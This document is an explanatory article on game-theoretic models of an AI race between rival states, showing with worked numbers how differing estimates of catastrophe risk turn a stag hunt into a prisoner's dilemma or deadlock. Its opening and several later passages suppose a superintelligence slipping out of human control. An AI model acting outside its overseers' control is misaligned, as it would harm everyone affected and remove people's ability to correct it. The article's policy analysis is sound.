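# When Rival States Disagree About AI Catastrophe Risk: How a Stag Hunt Becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

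## How the feared risk decides which game two states are playing

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do, and skimp on safety to save time. Among states, the main contestants are the United States and China. Some researchers and officials fear that the race could end in catastrophe, at worst through *loss of control* of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The system would act outside human control and nobody could bring it back, which would be a disaster for the winner of the race as well as the loser.

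Two governments that both fear an AI catastrophe have an obvious reason to slow down together. A government that thinks the danger is small has much less reason to do so, and its rival has to take that into account. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how these two situations differ.

### Race or restrain

Take two states, A and B. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, either to *race* (speed up AI development at the expense of safety) or to *restrain* (hold to a slower and safer pace, of which a pause is the extreme form). Two choices on each side give four outcomes. The value of an outcome to a player is that player's payoff, and the payoffs have traditional names, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) lists. For state A they fall like this, and B's are the mirror image:

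| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
| **A races** | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player does. A *dominant strategy* is a best reply to everything the other player might do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict the other's choice. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for both players, and some games have more than one.

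Suppose A's government expects superintelligence to bring military dominance and thinks loss of control unlikely. It ranks the outcomes T, R, P, S, from best to worst. Racing is then A's dominant strategy, because A does better by racing whether B restrains (T beats R) or races (P beats S). If B has the same ranking, both states race and get P, although both prefer R. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation around 1950, usually get the credit for discovering it. The name comes from a later story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other.

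Now suppose A's government is badly frightened of losing control. It would rather see both states show restraint than win the race, so its ranking is R, T, P, S. If B restrains itself, A's best reply is to do the same. If B races, the danger is there anyway, and A would rather face it with a chance of winning, so A races too. If both states have this ranking, the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both states prefer the first, but which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is the *stag hunt*, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma.

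In *deadlock* the ranking is T, P, R, S. A's government sees so little danger in AI, or expects so much from it, that it would rather have both states race than both restrain. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but when two such states race, neither would prefer mutual restraint.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Equilibrium | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Both race | Enforcement |
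| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Both restrain, or both race | Assurance |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Both race | Persuasion or side payments |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone won't restrain either side, because each wants to break it and knows the other does too. A treaty needs a penalty large enough to make racing while the other side restrains itself (T) worse than mutual restraint (R). The political scientist Robert Jervis noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that repetition can supply this penalty, since a state that expects to play indefinitely may lose future cooperation if it cheats now. Repetition deters little if a single round can settle the contest permanently, as many people who want to race for superintelligence expect.

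Two states in a stag hunt don't want to cheat a partner that keeps the bargain. Each only needs to see that the other is keeping it, and inspection may be enough for that. Inspection doesn't help with a state in deadlock, because that state doesn't want a bargain. Somebody has to persuade its government that the danger is greater than it thinks, or offer it a side payment for restraint, which is a benefit from outside the game such as access to markets or technology.

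### Fear as the switch

A state's fear of catastrophe can change how it ranks the outcomes. If mutual restraint removes the danger, we can measure the other outcomes against it. A state that races alone expects a gain *g* from its lead and a loss *c* from catastrophe, where *c* is its own estimate of the probability times the damage. Racing alone is then worth *g* − *c* more than mutual restraint. The state ranks racing alone (T) above mutual restraint (R) when *g* is larger than *c*, and below it when *c* is larger. If *c* is so small that even a mutual race looks better than mutual restraint, the state is in deadlock. So as *c* rises from zero, a state can pass from deadlock through the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, even if its chips, army and rival don't change.

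*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a student essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, develops the same idea by treating each payoff as perceived benefit minus perceived harm. In its examples, two states that are confident of building beneficial AI end up in deadlock, and two that think the harm far outweighs the benefit end up in a stag hunt. The essay wrongly calls cooperation the dominant strategy in the stag hunt, which would make trust unnecessary. Root describes a similar shift in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper. His one-shot game between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and he finds that adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

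This can happen even when catastrophe seems unlikely, because *c* also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates that if a government thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to cancel the attraction of racing alone. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability and still be in different games if one thinks catastrophe would be worse than the other does.

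### Why the stag hunt is fragile

Jervis took the stag hunt from Rousseau. A party of hunters has trapped a stag. If every man stays at his post, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but each will stay only if he thinks the others will. Jervis gave several reasons why he might doubt it. Another hunter might not understand the situation, might lose his self-control when a rabbit runs past, or might himself suspect a third member of the party. A hunter who voices his doubts also makes the others expect him to leave, which gives them a reason to leave and him a stronger reason to do the same.

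Cooperation is harder for states than for hunters. A government that sincerely wants restraint cannot make its successors want it. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, which is the *security dilemma* of Jervis's title. Cooperation also depends heavily on how bad it is to keep cooperating when the other side defects. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. If superintelligence would put the loser of the race at the winner's mercy, each state may likewise race even if it prefers mutual restraint and trusts its rival.

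Sometimes officials do not even consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

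In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises from advocates of racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that sees a decisive weapon coming has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The advantage will probably be decisive only if capabilities jump very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people in the winning country enough power to overthrow its democracy. A government that understands these dangers should prefer mutual restraint to winning, which puts R (the payoff from mutual restraint) above T (the payoff from racing while the rival holds back).

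Katzke and Futerman do not conclude that frightened states will hold back. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers Chinese dominance no better than loss of control, so it builds. Distrust drives this decision, because the same government with the same fears would do better to hold back if the chance of a Chinese project fell below 10 percent. They therefore think verification does not have to be perfect, as long as it reduces the doubt enough.

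Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had come to the opposite conclusion six months earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments alert enough to take the danger seriously will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. He notes that nuclear arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated by building more gained little. If both had given up all their warheads, a state that cheated with a crash programme would gain a great deal, and he expects a halt to superintelligence to be unstable for the same reason.

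Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously. He wants an American-led alliance to build up a lead of perhaps two years so that it can use part of that time to work on safety. Once China can see that it will lose, he would offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, a side payment in game-theory terms, in return for limits on the technology.

Aschenbrenner's case for racing conflates two motives. One is the wish to break out while the rival holds back, which means preferring racing alone (T) to mutual restraint (R). The other is the fear that the rival will break out first, which is just as strong in a stag hunt and which good inspection could relieve. Only the first motive makes racing the dominant strategy, so the dispute is over the value of racing alone. Aschenbrenner thinks a long lead gives a state time to be cautious, which would make a lone racer the safest kind. Katzke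 and Futerman reply, in effect, that a lone racer still faces sabotage or war and must manage a leap in capability that may be too fast for anyone to handle.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on their assumption about motives. If governments seek survival and have no interest in supremacy for its own sake, *g* is close to zero and even a modest *c* exceeds it. A government that wanted supremacy could accept that all the dangers they describe are real and still rank T first. A two-by-two table cannot show which ranking a government holds, because the rankings are inputs to the table. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), went further and argued that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars had used them to explain.

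### One unworried state is enough

Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about any government that sees the dangers as they do, their result requires two such governments. They assume that states are "informed and rational" and end by calling for "mutual understanding of the dangers".

That mutual understanding is missing if A is worried, with the ranking R, T, P, S, and B is unworried, with the ranking T, R, P, S. B races whatever A does. A knows this, so it can only get P or S, and because it prefers P, it races too. Mutual racing is now the only equilibrium, as in a prisoner's dilemma, though both states would still prefer mutual restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers this case under asymmetric games, where one player with a dominant reason to defect is enough to produce mutual defection, provided that the other knows it and would rather not be the sucker. This return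 from a stag hunt to racing may be called *reversion*.

Assurance cannot stop the race, because an honest inspector in B's laboratories would only confirm that B is racing. Someone has to change B's payoffs, through penalties or rewards, or change B's mind about the danger. If B is in deadlock, the outcome is the same, but a deal has to offer B more because B prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint.

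All of this assumes that A prefers P to S. A government might instead prefer to lose because it thinks a two-sided race is much more dangerous than a one-sided one. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the risk that the first atomic test would vaporize the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring slavery under the Nazis to the risk of ending mankind. A state with Compton's ranking restrains alone and lets its unworried rival take the lead. When both states rank the outcomes T, R, S, P, with a mutual race last, the game is *Chicken*, in which each tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

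### The risk, the estimate and the belief about the estimate

The *true risk* is the chance that a race would end in catastrophe. It affects everyone, but no government can observe it, so each state ranks the possible outcomes using its own *estimate* of the risk. Jervis made the general point that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the actual situation. If two governments underestimate a grave danger, each can follow a dominant strategy and the result can be disaster. They can also give up the benefits of faster progress for nothing if they overestimate a slight danger.

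In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace illustrates the gap between the true risk and the estimate with several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates. Each city is determined to get its horse in before its enemies do, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. The fact that every city is hauling a horse does not show that doing so is in any city's interest, or even that the cities are unafraid. In a stag hunt, even a terrified government races if it distrusts its rival, so racing is weak evidence of a low estimate of the risk.

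A state also has a *belief about its rival's estimate* of the risk. In the example of reversion, A raced because it knew that B was unworried. A would also have raced if it had wrongly believed this, and B, however frightened, would have had to follow once it saw what A believed. Sometimes mere doubt about whether the rival is worried is enough to make both states race.

Governments can be bad at judging what a rival believes. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that only a country planning aggression had any cause to fear it. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a common error, in which officials assume the other side knows their intentions are peaceful and so take its alarm as proof of hostile intent. A government that thought its own fear of AI was obvious could make the same mistake and take a rival's racing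 as proof that the rival was unafraid.

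## A published race model with two different risk estimates

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a small model of a race between two countries that have the same estimate of the danger. We can test the claim that one unworried state is enough to start a race by changing that estimate for only one country.

### The model

Abraham and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace (restraint) and an accelerated pace (racing) that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of the countries will build AGI whatever they choose, so restraint means building it more carefully while still competing to be first.

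The payoffs depend on four numbers:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which still benefits once the technology spreads. It is positive, but normally smaller than *A*.
- *x* is the chance that a country which restrains will finish first against one that races. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
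- *c* is the expected cost of catastrophe, which both countries bear in full if either of them races. It covers loss of control, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and war between great powers.

In the notation of the payoff table, this gives each country:

- R (both restrain) = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- T (it races alone) = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
- S (it restrains alone) = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*
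- P (both race) = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. The first term is the racing gain *g*, which is the improvement in a country's chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. As before, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

P minus S is always *g*, because *c* appears in both and cancels. R minus P is always *c*, because a mutual race adds the danger without changing each country's even chance of winning.

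Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. Their advice about the United States and China follows from that assumption. If both countries think the prize outweighs the risk, they are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. If both think the risk outweighs the prize, they have a reason to coordinate. Abraham and colleagues leave "differing perceptions" and incomplete information to future work.

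### One worried state and one unworried state

The following calculation is this reference's own, and the numbers are only illustrative. Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3 for both states. The racing gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. State 1 puts the harm from catastrophe at 40, while State 2 puts it at 5 for the same technology. In the last column of the table, State 2's estimate is negative.

| Outcome | State 1, *c* = 40 | State 2, *c* = 5 | State 2, *c* = −5 |
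|---|---|---|---|
| R, both restrain | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| T, it races alone | 36 | 71 | 81 |
| P, both race | 20 | 55 | 65 |
| S, it restrains alone | 4 | 39 | 49 |
| Game it is playing | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |

At *c* = 5, State 2 races whatever State 1 does. If State 1 restrains, State 2 gets 71 by racing and 60 by restraining. If State 1 races, State 2 gets 55 by racing and 39 by restraining.

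State 1 would get 60 if both states restrained and only 36 if it raced alone. But State 2 is certain to race, so State 1 would get 20 by racing and 4 by restraining, and it races. The states end up with 20 and 55, when they could have had 60 each. By their own estimates, State 1 has lost 40 and State 2 has lost 5, which are their respective values of *c*. If State 1 is right about the danger, State 2 has also lost 40 without knowing it.

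State 1's fear of catastrophe does not deter it from racing once State 2 is racing. It gains 16 by racing too, and it would gain the same 16 if it put the loss from catastrophe at 400. The finance scholar David Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. If the system turns out to be misaligned, both the state that deploys first and the state that follows suffer, so the loss cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe does not deter the race.

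That conclusion is too broad for the RAND model. Tan compares two positions in a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues, as he notes, describe an earlier moment when both sides can still choose restraint. At that moment *c* matters a great deal, because it is the reason State 1 prefers 60 to 36.

The size of the disagreement matters less than whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for racing. Two states with estimates of 40 and 400 disagree tenfold, but both are still in a stag hunt. If the estimates are 17 and 15, the states nearly agree, but the second will race and the first will then race too. A disagreement about the prize can also start a race, even when the states agree about the risk. Suppose both states put *c* at 20, but State 2 thinks winning is worth 180. Its racing gain is then 0.2 × 160 = 32, so it races.

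### A state that would rather race

With *c* at −5, State 2 again races whatever State 1 does, by a margin of 21 if State 1 restrains and 16 if State 1 races. State 1 again races too, because it gets 20 from racing and only 4 from restraining. An observer would see the same behaviour as before, but State 2 now prefers the mutual race, which gives it 65, to mutual restraint, which would give it 60.

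Abraham and colleagues consider a negative *c* implausible, because it would mean that reckless development is a net benefit to society. They may be right about the actual value of *c*, but it is less safe to assume that every government believes the same. A leader who dismisses the danger and expects faster AI to bring growth and cures sooner would have a negative *c*. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested a more personal motive, which is that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an ageing decision maker dies or lives more or less forever.

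A state can also reach deadlock with a positive *c* if it thinks it is more likely to win a mutual race than a slower contest. Suppose State 2 keeps its estimate of 5 but expects to win 60 percent of mutual races and only half of the slower contests. The mutual race is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 63 to it, more than the 60 it expects from mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a similar case, in which the favourite is in deadlock at low levels of risk while its rival is not. So a government that believes its chips or engineers would win it the race may reject a deal that it would accept based on its risk estimate alone.

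### What each kind of rival will sign

A binding treaty that held both states to restraint would raise State 1's payoff from 20 to 60 and, at *c* = 5, State 2's payoff from 55 to 60. Both states therefore have reason to sign, but State 2 would break the treaty if it could, because racing alone is worth 71 to it.

A penalty on racing of more than 11 removes that temptation. With a penalty between 11 and 16, State 2 restrains only if it expects State 1 to do the same, so its payoffs become those of a stag hunt. Above 16, State 2 restrains whatever it expects State 1 to do. State 2 will agree to the penalty because it wants a rule that binds both states.

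However, State 2 gains only 5 from the treaty while State 1 gains 40, so State 2 can hold out for better terms. This gives any government a reason to look less worried than it is.

At *c* = −5, the same treaty would lower State 2's payoff by 5 points, so it won't sign. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued that cooperation loses its meaning if even one side prefers mutual defection, as State 2 does here. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) advised scholars who see a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realize a common interest. A government facing a racing rival can test for deadlock by offering a treaty with real inspections and penalties. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to accept. A refusal is harder to interpret, since the rival may be in deadlock, may be bargaining, or may distrust whoever would enforce the treaty.

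State 1 can still pay a rival in deadlock to show restraint. State 1 would gain 40 from mutual restraint and State 2 would lose 5, so any payment between 5 and 40 leaves both better off, if the two governments can measure gains and losses in the same units. Oye calls such a bargain issue linkage, because it joins one game to another, such as trade. The payment must be larger if nobody can enforce the deal. State 2 gets 81 by racing alone, so a reward that it receives only for restraint must exceed 21 to keep it from racing.

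Tan proposes a different use of money, in which the winner shares the prize with the loser to make winning less urgent. In the RAND model, moving 27.5 points from the winner to the loser narrows the gap between *A* and *B* from 80 to 25 and lowers *g* to 5. Any larger transfer puts the State 2 that estimates *c* at 5 into a stag hunt. No transfer works on the State 2 that estimates *c* at −5, because it would race for the sake of speed even if winner and loser got the same. Prize-sharing also depends on a promise by the eventual winner, and if AGI brings the dominance that Tan expects, nobody will be able to enforce that promise.

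The remaining option is to persuade State 2 to raise its estimate. If the estimate rises from −5 to just above zero, an enforceable treaty becomes attractive to State 2. If it rises above 16, enforcement is unnecessary as long as each side trusts the other. Oye cites the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a precedent for teaching a rival about its own interests. American negotiators tried to explain to their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack if both can retaliate.

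The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate such a change of mind. In a single round, a player gets 2.4 for being unsafe while the other is safe, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Players who look only at the current round therefore see a deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk passes about 13 percent, mutual safety is worth more, so players who take the risk into account see a reason to make a deal.

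### What if the second racer adds to the danger?

State 1 followed State 2 into the race because, in the RAND model, the whole of *c* applies as soon as either state accelerates. Once State 2 has accelerated, State 1 can't avoid any of *c* by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racing states were more dangerous than one.

Suppose instead that each racer adds half the danger. State 1 then expects to lose 20 if one state races and 40 if both do. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 44 − 20 = 24 by holding back and 60 − 40 = 20 by joining the race. State 1 therefore holds back, and State 2 races alone. More generally, State 1 joins only if its own racing would add less than 16 to its expected loss.

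The disagreement ends mutual restraint under either assumption, but the assumption determines whether the worried state races or gives up the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out a fuller model of when a state would choose to pause.

The full charge makes sense if the first superintelligence settles everything. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* relies on this idea when it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds no danger. Its author accepts in the comments that if the loser's AI could cause one too, restraint could become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. The charge makes less sense if rivalry makes developers careless, or if two uncontrolled systems are worse than one.

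The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

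In this model, a pause by the leader reduces the danger because safety research catches up, while a pause by the laggard has no immediate effect on the risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that constant racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, both racing and paced development are equilibria, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the RAND model, by contrast, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, but the two firms in their model face the same known risk, so it does not cover a leader that sees less danger than the laggard.

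Fear of catastrophe can also make a state race harder. If State 1 thinks its own engineers are more careful than State 2's, it expects less harm from catastrophe if it wins the race than if State 2 does. Tan calls this difference a "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the harm a catastrophe would do by the extra chance of safety that a state credits to itself. If State 1 puts the harm at 400 and thinks its own AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the premium is 40. The worse the state thinks a catastrophe would be, the larger the premium, so a worried government that trusts its own laboratories may be the most eager to race.

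### When the states choose again and again

Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, which happens with probability *q* in each round. In rounds without AGI, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress, and this return may depend on the pace each has chosen.

If the countries stick to one pace throughout, these returns can outweigh the final prize. With *q* at 10 percent, State 2, at *c* = 5, will restrain alongside State 1 if mutual restraint earns it at least 1.2 points more per round than racing alone would. That could happen if customers avoid rushed products. If faster development is more profitable instead, even State 1 will race at the same *q* once the extra profit exceeds about 2.7 points a round. Abraham and colleagues say restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but this is true only if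 restraint earns more in the meantime.

Punishment can help sustain restraint even when the interim returns are the same at either pace. Suppose each state restrains until the other races, and then races forever. A state that cheats gets a head start for only one round, so its gain from racing is *q* times *g*. It also brings on the full loss from catastrophe. Restraint therefore holds if *c* is greater than *qg*. For State 2 at *c* = 5, that means *q* must be below about 31 percent. At *c* = −5 the threat never works, because the punishment is a mutual race and State 2 prefers that to mutual restraint.

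A round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond, which makes inspection valuable. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any month, State 2 is deterred when State 1 can catch it within seven months, but not when it takes eight. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in a different way, finding that pacing is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress. The threat of punishment must also be believable. If a second racer would add more than 16 to State 1's expected loss, State 1 would rather not punish State 2, and State 2 may guess this.

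The arrangement is weakest near the end. Abraham and colleagues keep *q* constant but note that it may change as the technology advances. Once *q* passes 31 percent a round, State 2 cheats. If both states can foresee that round, State 2 has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, since a race is about to start anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thought such unravelling mattered little in international relations, because governments seldom know which round will be the last. Tan is less hopeful about the final stretch, when a lagging state that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system of its own. If both states put *c* above 16, cooperation does not unravel in this way, because each prefers to match the other's restraint even in the last round.

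## A moratorium model in which the leader and the laggard fear different things

The two countries in the RAND model start level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues, models a race in which one country is ahead. A slow, careful contest suits the leader better than the laggard, because the leader expects to win whether the contest is slow or fast. In this model, a sufficiently worried state holds back even while its rival races, which never happens in the RAND model.

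Roussel and colleagues want to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban in October 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their summary for general readers, argues against the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that had warned a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

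### The leader, the laggard and the odds

Each state either races or restrains, once. Five quantities settle what happens:

- *Δ*, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means parity.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- *σ*, technological uncertainty, measures how easily the weaker state can win anyway.
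- *s*, the safety level, is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it builds. It is 1 for a winner that restrained and 0.85 for one that raced.
- *C* is the damage from losing control, which falls on both states. A *C* of 3 means a loss three times as large as the gain from a safe win.

*C* is the damage if the catastrophe happens, and *s* is its probability. The RAND model's lowercase *c* already includes that probability. Roussel and colleagues justify a 15 percent risk with surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster on this scale.

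A state that restrains can still win. If both restrain, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, so the "moratorium" in the formulas is a slow and perfectly safe contest. In the formulas, some state always builds superintelligence and *σ* affects only which one, although the paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

When both states choose the same pace, the leader wins with probability *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)), where exp is the exponential function. A state that races against a restraining rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*b*), where *b* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Setting the expected payoff from racing equal to the payoff from restraint and solving for *C* gives four thresholds. A state restrains when its *C* is at least this high:

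| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| If the rival restrains | *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − exp(−*b*))/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *Wp*(1 − exp(−*b*))/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
| If the rival races | *sW*(1 − *p*)(exp(*b*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sWp*(exp(*b*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

The numbers that follow are this reference's own example. Let *W* be 1, *σ* be 0.1 and the gap be 0.1. The leader then wins 73 percent of contests at equal pace, and racing alone multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5. The four possible pairs of choices lead to these chances, in percent:

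| Who races | Leader wins safely | Laggard wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.1 | 26.9 | 0 |
| Only the leader | 78.6 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Only the laggard | 37.8 | 52.9 | 9.3 |
| Both | 62.1 | 22.9 | 15.0 |

Because *W* is 1, a state's payoff is its chance of a safe win minus *C* times the chance of catastrophe, so the thresholds for *C* follow from the table. If the laggard restrains, racing raises the leader's chance of a safe win by 5.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 13.9, so the leader does better to restrain once its *C* exceeds about 0.4. If the laggard races, racing too raises those chances by 24 and 5.7 points, so the leader restrains only if its *C* exceeds about 4.3.

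The laggard has much more to gain by racing. If the leader restrains itself, racing nearly doubles the laggard's chance of a safe win, and the laggard will hold back only if its *C* is above about 2.8. If the leader races, restraint would lower the laggard's chance of a safe win by 15 points and reduce the danger by just 1.14 points, so the laggard would hold back only if its *C* were above about 13.4.

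### Four regions

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four regions, according to which outcomes are stable. In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, they face a stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. In *Safe Harmony*, both restrain without first needing to trust each other. In *Subversion*, the leader restrains and the laggard races to overtake it.

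In the example, a shared *C* below 2.8 puts the states in Preemption, and one between 2.8 and 4.3 puts them in Trust. Above 4.3 they are in Safe Harmony, because the leader restrains whatever happens and the laggard's best reply is to restrain too. Subversion requires a gap of more than about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, it covers values of *C* from 1.4 to 3.6.

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but also covers other cases. At a shared *C* of 2, the leader would match the laggard's restraint, but the laggard races anyway, so the leader does too. Reversion therefore occurs even though the two states agree completely about the danger and differ only in their prospects of winning. With these settings, Preemption covers the widest range of *C* at a gap of about 0.13, where it includes every value up to 3.1, although the paper associates it with near-parity. At exact parity it stops at 1.6,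 because neither state is far enough behind for a slow contest to look hopeless.

A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes the laggard easier to satisfy. Cutting *W* to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold from 2.8 to about 1.7, and doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers it to about 1.2.

### Giving each state its own fear

The paper treats *C* as an objective fact, the same for both states, and leaves unequal beliefs about it to future work. Each threshold depends only on the *C* of the state making the choice, so the extension is easy if each state knows the other's estimate. With the same settings as before:

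| Leader's *C* | Laggard's *C* | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Both restrain, or both race |
| 3 | 2 | Both race |
| 5 | 2 | Leader restrains, laggard races |
| 5 | 4 | Both restrain |
| 0.2 | 10 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 14 | Leader races, laggard restrains |

The first two rows match the RAND payoffs. Disagreement does no harm until one state's estimate no longer makes the game a stag hunt for that state, as happens when the laggard's estimate is 2.

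The states disagree more in the third row than in the second, yet they avoid a mutual race. On the scale where a safe win is worth 1, the leader expects −0.09 if it restrains and −0.13 if it races, so it lets the laggard go ahead. The wider disagreement is safer here, with a 9.3 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 15 percent.

The laggard values this outcome at 0.34, compared with −0.07 for a mutual race. A laggard that sees little danger therefore has a reason to encourage the leader's fears, and a leader that suspects this may discount honest warnings.

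A frightened leader also helps if the laggard is moderately worried. With the leader at 5 and the laggard at 4, mutual restraint is the only stable outcome, because the laggard knows that the leader will restrain itself whatever the laggard does.

Fear of catastrophe has much less effect on the laggard than on the leader. If the leader's estimate is 0.2 and the laggard's is 10, the laggard still races, even though it thinks catastrophe would be fifty times as bad as the leader does. It gives up only when its estimate reaches about 13.4. In this example, the laggard could not give up while the leader raced if they shared the same *C*, because the leader stops at a much lower *C* than the laggard.

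States may also agree about the damage and disagree about the probability. Suppose both put *C* at 4, but the laggard thinks racing carries less than a 15 percent risk. If the speed gained by racing stays the same, the laggard abandons mutual restraint once its own estimate of the risk falls below about 11 percent, a difference of only a few percentage points.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its partners. If China is the laggard, the evidence mainly concerns the leader, whose threshold for joining a moratorium is already low, at 0.4 in the example compared with 2.8 for the laggard. Evidence about Chinese fears would then be more useful.

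### Why anyone would restrain alone

In the RAND model, a state that holds back alone is no safer, because the full harm applies once either state races. In Roussel's model, the danger depends on how carefully the winner builds. A leader that holds back against a racing laggard still wins 38 percent of the time, and when it wins, nobody loses control. Its restraint therefore reduces the danger, and a leader that fears loss of control enough will accept the risk of being overtaken.

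The result also requires a slow state to have a real chance of winning. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, everything likewise depends on the winner's AI, but a state that pauses alone is certain to lose. Pausing alone therefore adds no safety in that model, and a state would be content to do it only if a catastrophe were certain whoever won.

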